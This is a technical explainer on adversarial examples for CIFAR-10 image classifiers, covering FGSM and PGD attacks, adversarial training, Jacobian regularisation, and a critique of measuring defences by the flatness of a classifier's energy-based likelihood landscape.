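# How flat a classifier's log-likelihood is around its inputs under standard training, adversarial training and Jacobian regularisation

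## Background: classifiers, adversarial examples and the two defences

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label for it. Changes too small for a person to notice can make such a network return a wrong label with high confidence. Adversarial training and Jacobian regularisation are two of the methods researchers have developed for training networks to resist these changes. The two methods look quite different, but Lin, Mittapalli and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Likelihood Landscapes* that both make a likelihood computed from the classifier change less steeply around each picture.

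### What a classifier computes

The running example is a small network for the CIFAR-10 dataset. The dataset contains 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes that include airplane, cat, dog and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network therefore receives an image x as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1.

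The network turns these 3,072 numbers into ten raw scores, one per class. The scores are the logits, written f(x), with f_c(x) for the logit of class c, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_c exp(f_c(x))

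Suppose the network outputs logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes when given a photograph of a cat. The exponentials are about 148.4 for cat, 20.1 for dog and 1 for each of the other eight classes, which sum to 176.5. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of 84% for cat, 11% for dog and a little under 0.6% for each remaining class. These are probabilities of a label given the image, so they don't directly give the probability of the image itself, which has to come from the likelihood interpretation of the classifier.

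Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For the cat photograph it is −log 0.84, or about 0.17. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss L(θ, x, y) depends on the network's weights θ (its adjustable numbers), the image x and the correct label y.

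Training holds the images fixed, computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One can also hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the 3,072 pixel values. The result, the input gradient ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The same algorithm, backpropagation, computes both gradients efficiently. In the cat example, the input gradient equals −0.16 times the slope of the cat logit, plus 0.11 times the slope of the dog logit, plus small contributions from the other eight logits. A step along it mainly lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit.

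### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest perturbation that would make the network output that label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. For every network and sample they studied, they found a perturbation that was hard to see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example in nearly the same way, as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one and makes the model give a wrong output.

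The word "well-crafted" is important in that definition because the direction of a perturbation can matter far more than its size. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of pixel values, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. This difference is relevant whenever someone draws conclusions about attacks from a network's behaviour along random directions.

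To say how large a perturbation δ is, researchers mostly use one of two distances:

- The l-infinity distance, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value.
- The l2 distance, ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary straight-line length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The l-infinity and l2 distances can differ greatly. Shifting all 3,072 values by 0.031 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.031 but an l2 distance of about 1.72. Shifting a single value by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 on both measures.

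A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance an attacker may move an input. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in l-infinity distance. Image files typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. This setting is the most commonly reported task on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021).

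A perturbation budget only approximates the limit below which changes are too small to alter what an image shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), human participants also failed to classify many of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust network had got wrong. Evidently, some perturbations within the budget do change what an image shows. This hardly matters for an undefended network, because far smaller perturbations are enough to make it misclassify images.

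### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The search that Szegedy and colleagues ran was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each of its 3,072 entries, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the same l-infinity budget could raise it more.

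Goodfellow and colleagues also explained that such a small step can change the label because the effects of many small pixel changes add up. In the cat photograph, the margin, which is the gap between the correct logit and the largest other one, is 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose that the margin has a slope of 0.025, positive or negative, with respect to each pixel value. Changing one value by 8/255 then shifts the margin by less than 0.001. Changing all 3,072 values, each in the direction that lowers the margin, reduces it by 3,072 × 0.025 × 8/255, or about 2.4, and the label flips to "dog". If the signs were chosen at random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.04. The total shift from aligned changes grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the l-infinity distance stays the same.

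Real networks are not linear, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The arithmetic still shows how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't guarantee that a gradient computed at the clean image will still point in the right direction 8/255 away.

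Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that brings the image back inside the budget. For an l-infinity budget, Π moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to the nearest edge of the permitted range. Implementations also keep all values between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues, for instance, tested their CIFAR-10 networks with five steps of 2/255 and a total budget of 8/255. Both FGSM and PGD need the network's gradients, so they suit an attacker who has a copy of the model.

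Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that no attack using only gradients gets much closer to the worst case than PGD. For several test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence but not proof, and they acknowledged that there could be isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient methods do not find.

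### Three training objectives

Standard training and the two defences minimise different quantities. The middle column of the table gives an expression for each method, and training adjusts the weights θ to make the average of that expression over the training images small.

| Training | Quantity to minimise | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | L(θ, x, y) | Give the correct label a high probability on unmodified images. |
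| Adversarial | max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) | Keep the loss low even at the worst perturbation within the budget. |
| Jacobian-regularised | L(θ, x, y) + (λ/2) · ‖J(x)‖² | Label images correctly while keeping the logits nearly constant under any small change of input. |

Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial training as choosing weights that minimise the maximum loss an attacker can cause by perturbing the inputs. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice one runs PGD against the current weights and takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. Because the weights keep changing, one has to repeat the attack throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a milder version, which gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM counterpart.

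They also tested whether random noise could replace adversarial examples in training. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and adversarial training cut this to 17.9%. Training on images with the same amount of randomly signed noise left the error at 86.2%. Such noise rarely lines up with the harmful direction, so the network sees almost no harmful perturbations during training.

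Jacobian regularisation adds the penalty ‖J(x)‖² to the ordinary loss, weighted by a coefficient λ, and uses no attack during training. The input-output Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of slopes of every logit with respect to every pixel value, with 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 entries for a CIFAR-10 network, and ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of their squares (the squared Frobenius norm). Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, promoted this penalty as a general-purpose way to stabilise a network against both random corruption and deliberate attack. To a first approximation, the Jacobian determines how far the logits move when the input changes, so shrinking it should reduce that movement whatever the direction of the change.

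### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack has perturbed them within a stated budget. The definition includes the attack because a weak one overstates the network's robustness. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Any such figure is an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack within the same budget.

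Without a defence, accuracy falls almost to zero under attack. A ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image network) that Lin and colleagues trained in the standard way reached 94.69% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.1% under their five-step PGD attack.

Defences recover much of this but reduce clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists at 8/255, which it tests with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. The models average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 percentage points lower than that of standard models with the same or a closely related architecture. Lin and colleagues used much smaller networks than the leaders on that list and a weaker attack, so the robust accuracies in their experiments are best compared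 with one another.

Adversarial training changes the images without changing the form of the loss. Jacobian regularisation instead adds a penalty to the loss, computed on the original images without an attacker or correct labels. Both defences raise robust accuracy, so a common change in the model's geometry might explain why they help. Fu Lin, Rohit Mittapalli, Prithvijit Chattopadhyay, Daniel Bolya and Judy Hoffman looked for one in a 2020 workshop paper. Hoffman had also co-written the Jacobian regularisation paper a year earlier. Lin and colleagues examined the likelihood that a classifier implicitly assigns to its inputs, and reported that both defences flatten it.

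## How a classifier assigns a likelihood to an input

*Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) showed how to compute a likelihood for the image itself from a classifier's logits, without changing the network. Lin and colleagues use this method, and all their results about flatness depend on it.

### From logits to a density over images

The construction comes from energy-based models. Such a model assigns every point x a single number, the energy E(x), and converts energies into a probability density:

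p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Low energy means high density. The normalising constant Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible x, and dividing by it makes the density integrate to 1. Almost any function that returns one number can serve as the energy, so we can build it from a classifier's logits.

Grathwohl and colleagues set the energy of an image x together with a label y to minus the corresponding logit, E(x, y) = −f_y(x). This gives a joint density over images and labels:

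p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Summing over all labels leaves the density of the image alone, which statisticians call the marginal density:

p(x) = Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) / Z

Taking logarithms gives the marginal log-likelihood:

log p(x) = log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) − log Z

The first term on the right, the log-sum-exp of the logits, is a smooth approximation to their maximum. With ten classes, it lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log 10 (about 2.3). For the cat photograph, it is log 176.5 = 5.17, slightly above the cat logit of 5. An image therefore gets a high likelihood if at least one of its logits is high.

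Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax formula for p(y|x), so this interpretation is consistent with the classifier's existing outputs. It is only a definition, however, because standard training never compares log p(x) with the actual distribution of images.

Computing Z would require summing exp(f_c(x)) over every class and every possible image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values with 256 settings each, so there are 256^3072 possible images, or about 10^7,398, which is too many to run a network on. Grathwohl and colleagues note that for most energy functions one can't even estimate Z reliably.

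Fortunately, Z depends on the network's weights but not on the input. It therefore cancels when one compares a perturbed image x′ with the clean image x:

log p(x′) − log p(x) = log Σ_c exp(f_c(x′)) − log Σ_c exp(f_c(x))

This difference is the relative likelihood, and a plot of it over a neighbourhood of x is the likelihood landscape. (Lin and colleagues' printed formula omits the two logarithms that their own definition of log p(x) requires.) Z doesn't cancel between networks, because each network has its own. We can therefore tell whether the likelihood falls faster around the cat photograph in one network than in another, but not which network gives the photograph the higher likelihood.

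### Three log-likelihoods and their slopes

The joint, marginal and conditional log-likelihoods are easy to confuse, but they respond differently to a change in the image. In the table, p without an argument is the vector of class probabilities, and e_y is the vector with a 1 at label y and zeros elsewhere. J is the input-output Jacobian, so multiplying its transpose Jᵀ by a vector gives a weighted sum of the logits' gradients with respect to the input.

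| Quantity | In terms of the logits | Slope with respect to x |
|---|---|---|
| log p(x, y) | f_y(x) − log Z | Jᵀe_y |
| log p(x) | log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) − log Z | Jᵀp |
| log p(y\|x) | f_y(x) − log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) | Jᵀ(e_y − p) |

The middle row follows from the chain rule. Differentiating the log-sum-exp multiplies the slope of each logit by exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)), which is the softmax probability of class c. The joint log-likelihood is the sum of the other two, so its slope is the sum of their slopes.

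Only log p(y|x) is used as the training loss, with its sign reversed. For the cat photograph, the slope of log p(x) is a weighted average of the logit slopes, because its weights are 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and small positive values for the rest, which sum to 1. The slope of log p(y|x) is the input gradient of the loss with its sign reversed, and its weights are 0.16 for cat, −0.11 for dog and slightly negative for the rest. These sum to 0, so the slope of the loss depends only on differences between the logit slopes.

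As the cat probability approaches 1, the weights in the loss slope all shrink to zero, while the slope of log p(x) approaches that of the cat logit. The loss can therefore be almost flat around a confidently classified image even where the likelihood is steep. FGSM and PGD are designed to raise the loss, not to lower log p(x), so whether they also lower it has to be tested experimentally. Lin and colleagues built their measure of flatness from the approximate mass score, which is minus the length of Jᵀp, the slope of log p(x).

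### A worked example

A network with three classes, cat, dog and truck, might output logits of (4, 1, 0) for a clean photograph of a cat and (3, 1.5, 0) after a small perturbation. The exponentials sum to 58.3 for the clean image and 25.6 for the perturbed one, so the log-sum-exp falls from 4.07 to 3.24. The relative likelihood is −0.82, so the perturbed image has about 44% of the clean image's density.

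Now add 0.82 to all three logits of the perturbed image:

| | Clean | Perturbed | Perturbed, with 0.82 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (4, 1, 0) | (3, 1.5, 0) | (3.82, 2.32, 0.82) |
| Relative likelihood | 0 | −0.82 | 0 (up to rounding) |
| Probability of cat | 93.6% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Probability of dog | 4.7% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Probability of truck | 1.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Loss for "cat" | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

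Adding 0.82 to every logit of the perturbed image removes the drop in likelihood without changing any class probability, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, exp(0.82), which cancels. Adding 2 instead would make the perturbed image more likely than the clean one, with the same probabilities and loss.

### The logit-shift objection

The amount added to the logits can vary arbitrarily from image to image, as long as it is the same for every class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, proved that adding a function g(x) to all logits changes the slope of every logit by ∇g(x) but leaves the loss and its slope unchanged. They concluded that individual logits and their slopes are meaningless on their own. The same applies to log p(x), whose slope also changes by ∇g(x)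 because it is a weighted average of the logits' slopes, with weights that sum to 1.

A classifier's decisions do not determine its likelihood landscape, which is a serious objection to relying on such landscapes. For any positive density q(x) over images, adding log q(x) − log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) to every logit gives a network with the same class probabilities whose marginal density is exactly q. If q is uniform, this amounts to subtracting the log-sum-exp from every logit. The landscape is then flat around every image, but an attacker who follows the loss gradient still finds the same adversarial examples. This change would leave the robust accuracy of Lin and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 at 0.1%.

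Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a shift into VGG19, an image classifier. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. The class probabilities stayed the same, but Grad-CAM, which uses logit gradients to locate the parts of an image behind a prediction, now highlighted the upper left corner instead of the soccer ball or dog elsewhere in the picture. Heatmaps computed from the class probabilities didn't change. Lerma and Lucas also showed that further training wouldn't remove the shift, because the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero.

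Grathwohl and colleagues described this freedom as an "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits" and used it to train networks to fit log p(x) to the data as well as to classify. Lin and colleagues applied the same formula to networks that had not been trained this way, so the objection applies much more directly to their work.

### What training does with the freedom

A network could have an arbitrary shift, but trained networks don't necessarily have one. Lerma and Lucas had to add theirs by hand, through a fixed connection that training could not alter. In an ordinary classifier, the last layer multiplies a vector of features by a weight matrix and adds a bias for each class. Each column of the matrix holds the weights from one feature to all the classes. The sum of the logits is therefore the total of each feature times its column's sum, plus the sum of the biases. If every column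 sums to zero, the average logit is the same for every image.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives how these column sums change during training. Adding the same number to every entry of a column shifts all logits equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradients within a column always add up to zero. Gradient descent alone therefore never changes the column sum. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, makes the sum decay exponentially towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and 60,000 steps without momentum, for example, about 5% of the initial sum would remain. Kunin and colleagues recorded the column sums while training VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, and they closely matched the predicted decay.

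Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved that the column sums are the only independent quantities that a softmax classification layer conserves in this way. They also found that the sums are zero at the optimum under weight decay.

These results have a useful consequence for log p(x). Suppose that the column sums have decayed to zero, and leave out the constant from the biases, which cancels in relative likelihoods anyway. The C logits of every image then sum to zero. Since log p(c|x) is the logit of class c minus the log-sum-exp, averaging over classes gives

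log p(x) = −(1/C) Σ_c log p(c|x) − log Z

Because the logits must now sum to zero, they can no longer be shifted together, and the class probabilities determine the likelihood up to a constant. In the three-class example, subtracting the mean from each set of logits changes the relative likelihood from −0.82 to −0.66, so the likelihood still falls.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it changes what the landscape means. The right-hand side is smallest when all classes are equally probable and grows as some of them become very improbable. A steep landscape around an image would then mean that the class probabilities become more even away from the image. Steepness would therefore describe the classifier's confidence, which need not be related to how common such images are.

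How far the reply applies depends on the training method and the optimiser. The argument about column sums covers any loss that depends on the logits only through softmax, so it applies to both standard and adversarial training. It doesn't cover the Jacobian penalty, which grows with any slope that the logits share, but that penalty pushes the shared slope towards zero, which supports a similar conclusion. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so gradients that sum to zero no longer keep the column sum constant. Marcotte and colleagues looked for conservation laws under a simplified version of Adam in two-layer linear networks and found none except in the trivial case with one unit per layer.

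### Energy scores as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

There is also empirical evidence against the objection that log p(x) is arbitrary, because it helps tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) used the log-sum-exp of ordinary classifiers to flag inputs from outside the training distribution. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 network had a softmax confidence (the probability of its top class) of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The log-sum-exp separated them much more clearly, at 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and 7.11 for the SVHN image.

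They then tested the score on six unfamiliar datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, softmax confidence accepted 51.0% of the unfamiliar images on average, and the energy score accepted 33.0%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 80.4% and 73.6%.

The energy score's advantage is less consistent on another common measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. A score that can't distinguish the two gets 50%. For the CIFAR-10 network, average AUROC rose only from 90.9% with softmax confidence to 91.9% with the energy score, and the energy score did worse on two of the six datasets, textures and house numbers.

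This does not show that the log-sum-exp tracks the density of images. Liu and colleagues describe the energy score as "provably aligned" with that density, and *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats the claim, but the proof only restates the definition of p(x). If one defines p(x) as exp(−E(x))/Z, then low energy means high p(x), whether or not p(x) resembles the distribution that the images came from.

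Models that more plausibly represent that distribution do worse at detection. The next table compares AUROC values from Grathwohl and colleagues and Liu and colleagues for models trained on CIFAR-10. Glow is a generative model that computes exact likelihoods and is trained to maximise them.

| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p(x) from Glow | 5% | 55% | 57% |
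| log p(x) from Grathwohl and colleagues' model | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Log-sum-exp of an ordinary classifier | 91% | 87% | 78% |
| Softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier | 93% | 85% | 62% |

Glow almost always assigns a higher density to images of house numbers than to images like those it was trained on. The networks that Grathwohl and colleagues trained to fit log p(x) do better, but an ordinary classifier's log-sum-exp, which was not trained to fit log p(x), beats them on all three datasets. The two ordinary classifiers in the table come from different papers, so small differences between the last two rows mean little. A score can evidently be good at detection without being a good density, and vice versa.

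A simpler explanation is that classification training raises the log-sum-exp of familiar images. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss lowers the energy of the correct label and raises the energies of the others, and that the overall energy falls because the correct label dominates. If training adjusted the logits directly, a step of size η down the loss would change them by η(e_y − p), and would change the log-sum-exp by η(p_y − Σ_c p_c²) to first order. This is never negative when the correct class has the highest probability, because the sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability. Real training adjusts weights that all images share, so the calculation only indicates a tendency. But it explains how the log-sum-exp could come to reflect familiarity even if the classifier hasn't learned the density of its inputs.

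The log-sum-exp's advantage over softmax confidence also does not prove that the shift contains information. Even when the logits sum to zero, the log-sum-exp depends on the probabilities of all classes, including tiny ones that hardly affect the top probability. Two images with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 can therefore have very different log-sum-exps.

*TriScore* (2026) describes energy as stronger than softmax confidence in many large-scale settings. But it adds that some classes receive systematically larger logits than others even when the evidence in the image is no stronger, so an image's raw energy depends partly on which class it resembles. *TriScore* therefore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. These offsets mostly cancel in a likelihood landscape, as long as the same class dominates throughout the neighbourhood.

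Others have retrained the network to widen the gap. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it to give high energy to a large collection of other web images, which cut the share of undetected unfamiliar images from 33.0% to 3.3%. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) does something similar with altered copies of the training images. Improvements of this size suggest that standard training leaves the energy far from ideal even for detection.

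### The conjecture of unintended alignment

Srinivas and Fleuret asked whether standard training might align the logits with the data density as a side effect. The slopes of logits can be arbitrary, yet in ordinary networks they often highlight the object in the picture. If all classes are equally common, the slope of logit y is also the slope of log p(x|y), the log-density that the classifier implicitly assigns to images within class y. They conjectured that the slopes highlight the object because this implicit density resembles the real one.

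To test the idea, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 with extra terms that made the implicit density fit the data better or worse. They then started from random inputs, changed the pixels to raise one class's logit, and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class in the resulting images. It did so for 59.5% of the images from the standard network, 72.8% from the network trained for a better fit and 16.4% from the one trained for a worse fit. A network trained with a penalty on the slope of its logits reached 80.1%, although this penalty doesn't explicitly train the network to model the data. The standard network's logits therefore carry some information about what images of a class look like.

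But another measurement by Srinivas and Fleuret counts against the conjecture. They added Gaussian noise to real images and computed the ratio of the noisy image's density to the original's. In the standard network, the average ratio was above 1, meaning the noisy images were more likely than the real ones. If the network's implicit density matched the data, the real images should be more likely.

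This also seems to conflict with the steep drop in log p(x) that Lin and colleagues reported around CIFAR-10 images. But the two experiments used different datasets and kinds of noise, and Srinivas and Fleuret measured the logit of one class, whereas Lin and colleagues measured the log-sum-exp of all the logits. Average ratios can also mislead, because they can exceed 1 even when the likelihood falls for most images. If the density halves for three images and quadruples for a fourth, the average ratio is 1.375. So the results may be compatible, but they give little reason to think that a standard network's landscape follows the true density of images. Srinivas and Fleuret left open why standard training would produce such an alignment, but suggested that stochastic gradient descent might act as a mild penalty on the slopes.

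## Measuring flatness along random directions

The relative likelihood depends on 3,072 pixel values, too many to plot directly. Lin and colleagues therefore plot it on planes through the space of images, each centred on a test image. They also summarise many of these plots in one number per network, Φ-flatness. Both methods measure how a network responds to random changes, but an attack can change the likelihood far more than a random perturbation of the same size.

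### The landscape plot

To choose a slice, they draw two random directions, d and d⊥, at right angles to each other. Each direction is a list of 3,072 entries, all of them +1 or −1. The plot covers the images

x′ = x + ε₁·d + ε₂·d⊥

for a grid of values of ε₁ and ε₂, and the height at each grid point is the relative likelihood of x′. The clean image is in the centre, at height zero.

Two lists of signs are at right angles exactly when they agree in half of their positions, which here is 1,536. Moving 8/255 along one axis changes every pixel value by 8/255. Moving 8/255 along both axes therefore changes half of the values by 16/255 and leaves the rest unchanged, so a square plot that extends to 8/255 on each axis includes images outside the usual l-infinity budget. The images within the budget form a diamond that covers half the square.

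Lin and colleagues' printed formula for the relative likelihood omits the logarithms. In the three-class example with cat, dog and truck, it gives 25.6 − 58.3 = −32.7 instead of −0.82. Adding 3 to every logit of both images leaves the true relative likelihood at −0.82 but multiplies the printed quantity by exp(3), to about −658. Each sum of exponentials equals Z·p(x), so without the logarithms the unknown constant Z multiplies the difference instead of cancelling. The omission is probably a misprint, because the captions in their paper refer to Δ log p(x). It doesn't affect their flatness score, which they derive from the correct expression.

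Other researchers draw similar plots of the loss but choose the directions differently. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the sign of the loss gradient for one axis and the signs of Gaussian noise for the other. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) uses the signed gradient of the network under study and an orthogonal adversarial direction computed from a different network, so neither axis is random.

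The length of the directions also matters. *DRIFT* (2025) plots the loss of a defended network along two random orthonormal directions, on a 41 by 41 grid extending 3/255 each way. The loss varies by only about 0.00005 across the grid, which the paper takes as a sign that the defence does not rely on misleading gradients. But orthonormal directions have length 1, whereas a direction with 3,072 entries of ±1 has length √3,072, or about 55. If the directions really have length 1, even the corners of the plot are only 0.017 from the clean image in l2 distance. Spread evenly over an image of CIFAR-10 size, that changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of one of the 255 brightness steps. Almost any network would look flat at this scale, so the plot is weak evidence.

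### From the plot to a score

The height of a plot can't easily be compared across thousands of images, so Lin and colleagues measure slopes instead. They use the approximate mass score, which Grathwohl and colleagues had introduced as a test for unfamiliar inputs:

s(x) = −‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖₂ = −‖Jᵀp‖₂

The score is zero where the likelihood is locally flat and becomes more negative as the slope gets steeper. The slope doesn't involve Z, so backpropagation can compute the score exactly.

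Grathwohl and colleagues reasoned that a high density at one point doesn't make that point a likely sample. Samples come from the typical set, the regions that hold a lot of probability in total, and a narrow spike of density holds very little. They expected the density to change rapidly around a high-likelihood point outside the typical set, so a steep slope should indicate an unfamiliar input.

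This reasoning is only a heuristic, and it fails even for a standard Gaussian. In 3,072 dimensions, the Gaussian's density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away. The gradient of the log-density at a point x has length ‖x‖, so its length is 0 at the origin and about 55 at an ordinary sample. The origin would therefore count as more familiar than the samples under the approximate mass score.

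In their experiments, the approximate mass score worked well for their own density-trained model. Using it instead of log p(x) raised the AUROC from 67% to 83% for house numbers, from 67% to 82% for CIFAR-100 and from 75% to 79% for faces. It lowered the AUROC for faces from 70% to 66% with IGEBM, an earlier energy-based model, and from 57% to 29% with Glow, a generative model. They didn't report the score for an ordinary classifier, the kind of network Lin and colleagues applied it to.

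Lin and colleagues compute Φ-flatness in three steps. For a test image x, they draw n random planes and compute the approximate mass score at every grid point x′ in each plane. They add up the scores within each plane and average the sums over the planes:

φ(x) = (1/n) Σ_j Σ_(x′ in plane j) s(x′)

Finally, they average φ(x) over all N test images:

Φ = (1/N) Σ_i φ(x_i)

φ adds up the scores within a plane instead of averaging them, so the size of Φ depends on the number of grid points. If the slope had length 10 everywhere, an 11 by 11 grid would give a Φ of −1,210 and a 41 by 41 grid would give −16,810. Lin and colleagues don't report the number of grid points, how far the grid extends or the number of planes. A Φ of −1,000 therefore can't be interpreted on its own, and other researchers can't compare their networks with the published values. Networks measured on the same grid can still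 be compared with each other, because the number of points cancels from the ratio of their Φ values. How far the grid extends could still affect that ratio, because one network's slopes may grow faster with distance from the clean image than another's.

The paper also describes the sign of Φ inconsistently. Φ is never positive, and values closer to zero mean a flatter landscape. The tables follow this convention, with an upward arrow next to "Flatness" meaning higher is flatter. But the text describes stronger defences as having a "lower" score, which makes sense only if "lower" refers to the absolute value. Undefended networks have the most negative values in the tables, so the tables' convention is the one to follow.

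### What a random direction reveals

The random planes only determine where Φ is measured. At each grid point, Φ records the length of the full gradient across all 3,072 dimensions, not just the two in the plot. This length is still closely related to the slopes along random directions.

Write g for the gradient of log p(x) at the clean image and d for the number of input values. The slope along a unit vector u is the inner product g·u. The squares of the d entries of u sum to 1, and no entry is special in a random direction, so each squared entry averages 1/d. We can rotate the coordinates so that g points along the first axis, which gives

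average of (g·u)² = ‖g‖² / d

The typical slope along a random unit direction is therefore ‖g‖/√d, or about 1/55 of the gradient's length for a CIFAR-10 image.

A random vector of signs has length √d, which cancels the 1/√d in the typical slope along a random unit vector. Adding ε times such a vector to x therefore typically changes log p(x) by about ε‖g‖. Apart from its sign, the approximate mass score at the clean image is thus the typical slope along an axis of the landscape plot.

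The score is more reliable than a single plot because the slopes vary a lot from one random direction to the next. On average, a random plane captures 2/3,072 of the gradient's squared length, or less than 0.07%. About one plane in ten has a tilt less than a third of the typical one, so a network can easily look flat in a single plot. The gradient's length does not depend on which plane is chosen.

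### The worst case within the same budget

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives how much a small perturbation can raise the loss when an attacker chooses the best direction instead of a random one. To first order, the largest increase under an l-infinity budget of ε is ε times the l1 norm of the loss gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. An FGSM step achieves this increase because it follows the sign of every entry.

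The same algebra applies to log p(x). The largest first-order drop within the budget is ε‖g‖₁, which the attacker reaches by moving each pixel value by ε against the sign of its slope. Moving each pixel value by ε with a random sign typically changes log p(x) by ε‖g‖₂ to first order.

Suppose the 3,072 entries of g look like draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.025. The length of g is then 0.025 × √3,072, or about 1.39. The average absolute value of an entry is √(2/π) × 0.025, or about 0.020, so the l1 norm is about 61.3. With a budget of 8/255, a perturbation with random signs typically changes log p(x) by 0.043, which changes the density by about 4%. The worst perturbation lowers log p(x) by 1.92, which reduces the density by 85%. The worst-case change in log p(x) is larger than the typical random change by a factor of √(2/π) × √3,072, or about 44.

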